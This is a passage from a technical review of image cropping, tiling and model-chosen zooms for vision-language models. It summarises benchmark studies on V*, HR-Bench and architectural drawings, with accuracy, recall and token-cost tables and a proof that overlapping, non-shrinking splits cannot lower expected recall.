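Later tests suggest that the crops contributed little to these gains. *Learning to Focus and Precise Cropping* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) replaced DeepEyes' crops with random noise, and the model's V* accuracy fell only from 85.9% to 85.4%. Even with the whole image limited to 1,024 tokens, noise lowered accuracy by only 1.1 points on V* and 4 points on a smaller version of HR-Bench 8K. The model had often reached an answer before it cropped.

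Zhao and colleagues attribute this to training in which the whole image and the crop had the same resolution, so the crop contained nothing new. To fix this, they shrank the whole image during training until the model's answer changed, but still took crops from the original. This encouraged the model to draw overly large boxes, so they added a second training stage that rewards precise ones.

*The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (Wang, Peng et al., 2026) tested six cropping models with and without their tools. DeepEyes scored 83.3% on V* either way, so its training had probably improved how it reads whole images. Cropping raised Mini-o3's V* score by 5.5 points and Qwen3-VL-8B's by 6.9, but it lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's score on a smaller version of MME-RealWorld by 3.7 points.

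Qwen3-VL-8B's gain on V* came almost entirely from the 21% of runs in which a crop provided useful evidence and the model stopped in time. In another 71%, the model was confident before it cropped, or the crops barely affected its answer.

### Tiles and zooms on 601 questions

Vohra and Xu tested whether cropping helps current commercial models. They collected 601 multiple-choice questions about small details in large photos: 191 from V*, 150 from HR-Bench 8K, and 260 about satellite and monitoring images from MME-RealWorld. Each question had an extra option for when the image did not show enough detail. They marked a question wrong if the model chose this option or the service rejected the photo.

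They sent each photo to six models in several ways:

- **Whole:** the original photo at the service's default setting.
- **Tiles:** an overview and four or nine tiles cut from the original, each overlapping its neighbours by a tenth. Only photos at least 4,000 pixels long got nine tiles.
- **Two-step zoom:** the model first names the region it needs, then receives an overview and a crop of that region with a margin.

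Unlike a tiling model's own software, this method cuts the tiles before the service can shrink the photo. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | Whole | Up to nine tiles | Two-step zoom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 59.2 | 73.7 | 73.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 72.4 | 83.5 | 81.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 58.6 | 70.5 | 72.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 68.1 | 80.5 | 83.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 38.6 | 65.7 | 70.2 |
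| GPT-6.1 Sol | 50.7 | 83.7 | 82.2 |

Tiles added 11.1 to 14.5 points for Claude and Gemini. Gemini's highest resolution setting added only 5.5 points for Flash-Lite and 3.7 for Flash.

The 33-point gain for GPT-6.1 Sol came mostly from avoiding rejection. OpenAI's default setting rejected 215 of the 601 photos, and Sol correctly answered 79.0% of the questions about the rest. If the rejected photos were as difficult as the rest, accepting them whole would have accounted for about 28 of the 33 points.

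The two-step zoom used about 40% as many image tokens as tiling, counting both calls. It scored slightly higher than tiling on Gemini, but the differences were within the margin of error. On Luna it scored 4.5 points higher, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 7.5 points. Gemini Flash-Lite returned valid coordinates for 87% of questions and Gemini Flash for 96%. For the remaining questions, the second call sent the whole photo.

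### Gains on photos that were not shrunk

Claude received 304 of the photos at full size, so tiling them could not restore lost pixels. Tiling still raised accuracy on these photos by 12.2 points for Haiku and 5.3 for Sonnet. On the 297 photos that Claude shrank, the gains were 16.8 and 17.2 points. The full-size photos accounted for about 43% of Haiku's total gain and 24% of Sonnet's.

Vohra and Xu suggest that tiles also help because a small object fills more of each image. Claude does not enlarge the tiles, so an object in one of these photos covers about the same number of tokens in a tile as in the whole photo. The benefit may come from separating the object from its surroundings or from showing it twice. Sending the whole photo twice would have helped distinguish these explanations.

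*What Does a Zoom Actually Add?* reports a similar effect. The two Qwen models gained 11 to 15 points on V* from a crop even when they had already received the photo at full resolution, so cropping evidently does more than undo downsampling.

### Confidence when a detail is lost

Vohra and Xu next examined questions that a model answered correctly with tiles but wrongly with the whole photo. They treated these as cases in which the whole photo had lost the detail. The table shows how the model responded to these questions when given the whole photo. A wrong answer counts as confident if the model gave it a confidence of at least 70 out of 100.

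| Model | Chose "not enough detail" | Confident wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 53% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 52% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 57% | 43% |

Both families responded that they could not tell in about half of these cases. When they chose an answer, Gemini always reported high confidence, whereas Claude usually reported low confidence.

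The preprocessing did not cause all these errors. Haiku gained 12.2 points on the 304 photos that Claude had not shrunk, so at least 37 of its errors involved full-size photos. Some other errors were probably due to chance, since between 8 and 37 answers per model changed from right to wrong when tiles replaced the whole photo.

Claude's replies can therefore show when to zoom. Tiling a photo only when Claude reported low confidence or too little detail produced 72.4% accuracy for Haiku and 82.9% for Sonnet. Both scores were within 1.4 points of tiling every photo and required only 62 to 70% of the image tokens. With the same policy, Gemini scored 2.7 to 3.7 points lower than with every photo tiled, because its confident errors did not trigger tiling.

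### Why a size check failed

A check before the call would make the first attempt unnecessary. Vohra and Xu designed a check that uses the image size, the service's limits and the sizes that were readable in their eye exam. They assume the important detail is 16 pixels tall and send the whole photo if a detail of that size would stay readable.

For Claude and Gemini at their default settings, the readable size stays below 16 pixels even in an 8K photo. The check therefore sent at least 96% of photos to these models whole, and it scored 11 to 14 points lower than tiling. For the OpenAI models, the check mainly identified photos that the service would reject.

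The readable size was too low a standard because answering a question about an object in a busy scene takes more detail than reading a clearly marked printed code. The median target in V* is 36 pixels across its shorter side, yet tiles still added 8 to 18 points for Claude and Gemini. Assuming an 8-pixel detail instead recovered about half of Claude's gain with about half the tokens.

Better size estimates would only partly solve the problem, because tiles also help on photos that Claude does not shrink. Tiling only the photos that Claude shrinks would add 8.3 of a possible 14.5 points for Haiku and 8.5 of a possible 11.1 for Sonnet. It would also use over 90% of the tokens needed to tile every photo.

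### When splitting cannot lower recall

Shi and colleagues studied a task in which a model must find every instance of an object, such as a symbol in an architectural drawing. They explain missed objects by two quantities. The first is the number of tokens an object spans on each side,

S = ms/t

where m is the object's size in original pixels, s is the scale factor of the resize and t is the width of a token in pixels. The second, L, is the load on one call: how much content the model must search and how many objects it must report.

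One of their drawings measures 11,236 by 7,698 pixels and contains symbols 74 pixels wide. Within a budget of 2,500 tokens of 32 pixels, the symbols shrink to about 13 pixels, so S is 0.40. Showing a whole image of W by H pixels at a chosen S takes at least

(WH/m²) × S²

tokens. At S = 1.5, this drawing needs about 35,000.

Splitting an image without enlarging it leaves S unchanged but lowers L if each piece goes into a separate call. When Shi and colleagues instead put eight pieces into one GPT-5.6 call at the same scale, recall (the share of objects found) fell from 0.77 to 0.47.

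They prove that splitting cannot lower expected recall if the split meets two conditions:

- No view zooms out. Objects must be at least as large in each view as in the whole image that the model would have received.
- Neighbouring views overlap by at least one object, so every object is complete in some view.

The proof assumes that, on average, a model does not find fewer objects when it receives less surrounding content or more tokens per object. The overlap guarantees that any object the model might find in the whole image appears in full in one view. Cropping to that view removes other content, and any enlargement adds tokens per object, so neither step lowers the expected number of such objects found. Adding this up over the whole image gives the result.

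Both conditions are necessary. Without overlap, a border can cut an object in every view that contains part of it. In the study, a two-by-two split cut 9 to 19% of the targets this way. A view that zooms out can make an object too small to recognise. The guarantee covers recall, but not false detections or questions that compare objects in different views.

### Test results and costs

Shi and colleagues tested the theory with about 187,000 requests to 12 models. On controlled images, 24 of 40 predicted orderings held with statistical significance and none reversed. They then applied a splitting rule that keeps S at 1.5 or higher to 34 architectural drawings and 60 floor plans. The table gives recall and the number of input tokens relative to sending the whole image.

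| Model | Drawings, whole → split | Tokens | Floor plans, whole → split | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 | 0.97 → 1.00 | 8.6× | 0.63 → 0.61 | 4.4× |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.83 → 0.92 | 5.2× | 0.51 → 0.56 | 3.1× |
| Gemini 3.8 | 0.62 → 0.90 | 7.6× | 0.25 → 0.43 | 6.8× |
| Gemini 4 | 0.85 → 0.98 | 7.5× | 0.50 → 0.57 | 6.7× |
| Qwen3-VL | 0.37 → 0.56 | 6.1× | 0.05 → 0.12 | 3.5× |

Recall rose significantly in five of the ten cases. Gemini 3.8 and Qwen3-VL improved on both drawings and floor plans, and Gemini 4 improved on drawings. Gains were largest where each object had the fewest tokens in the whole image. GPT-6.1 used 8.6 times as many tokens on the drawings but gained only 0.03 in recall, because it already found nearly everything. Its small decline on floor plans was not significant.

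Zooming out before tiling can lower recall. A common tiling method resizes every drawing so that symbols are 44 pixels wide, then cuts it into tiles. On one small drawing, this lowered S from 2.86 to 1.40 and GPT-5.4's recall from 1.00 to 0.75. Where symbols were already large, splits of this kind lowered recall in 19 of 21 combinations of model and data.

The assumption that more tokens do no harm also has exceptions. Four of 89 further comparisons went against the theory, all with OpenAI models that received larger images than the study's standard inputs. When GPT-5.6 received full drawings in a high-resolution mode, its F1 score, which combines recall with the accuracy of the reported positions, fell from 0.89 to 0.33.

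Letting a model choose its own zooms gave mixed results. GPT-5.6 reached an F1 score of 0.97 on full drawings, compared with 0.91 for fixed tiles, and averaged 11.4 zooms per drawing. On several drawings, it began by cropping in a regular grid, much as a tiling program would.

When Gemini 3.8 and Qwen3-VL chose where to zoom, they scored only 0.64 and 0.21 across all drawings. They counted the symbols about as accurately as they did with tiles, but often failed to convert positions in a crop into positions in the whole drawing. 64% of Gemini's points and 21% of Qwen's were close enough to a symbol, compared with 95% and 70% when ordinary software did the conversion.
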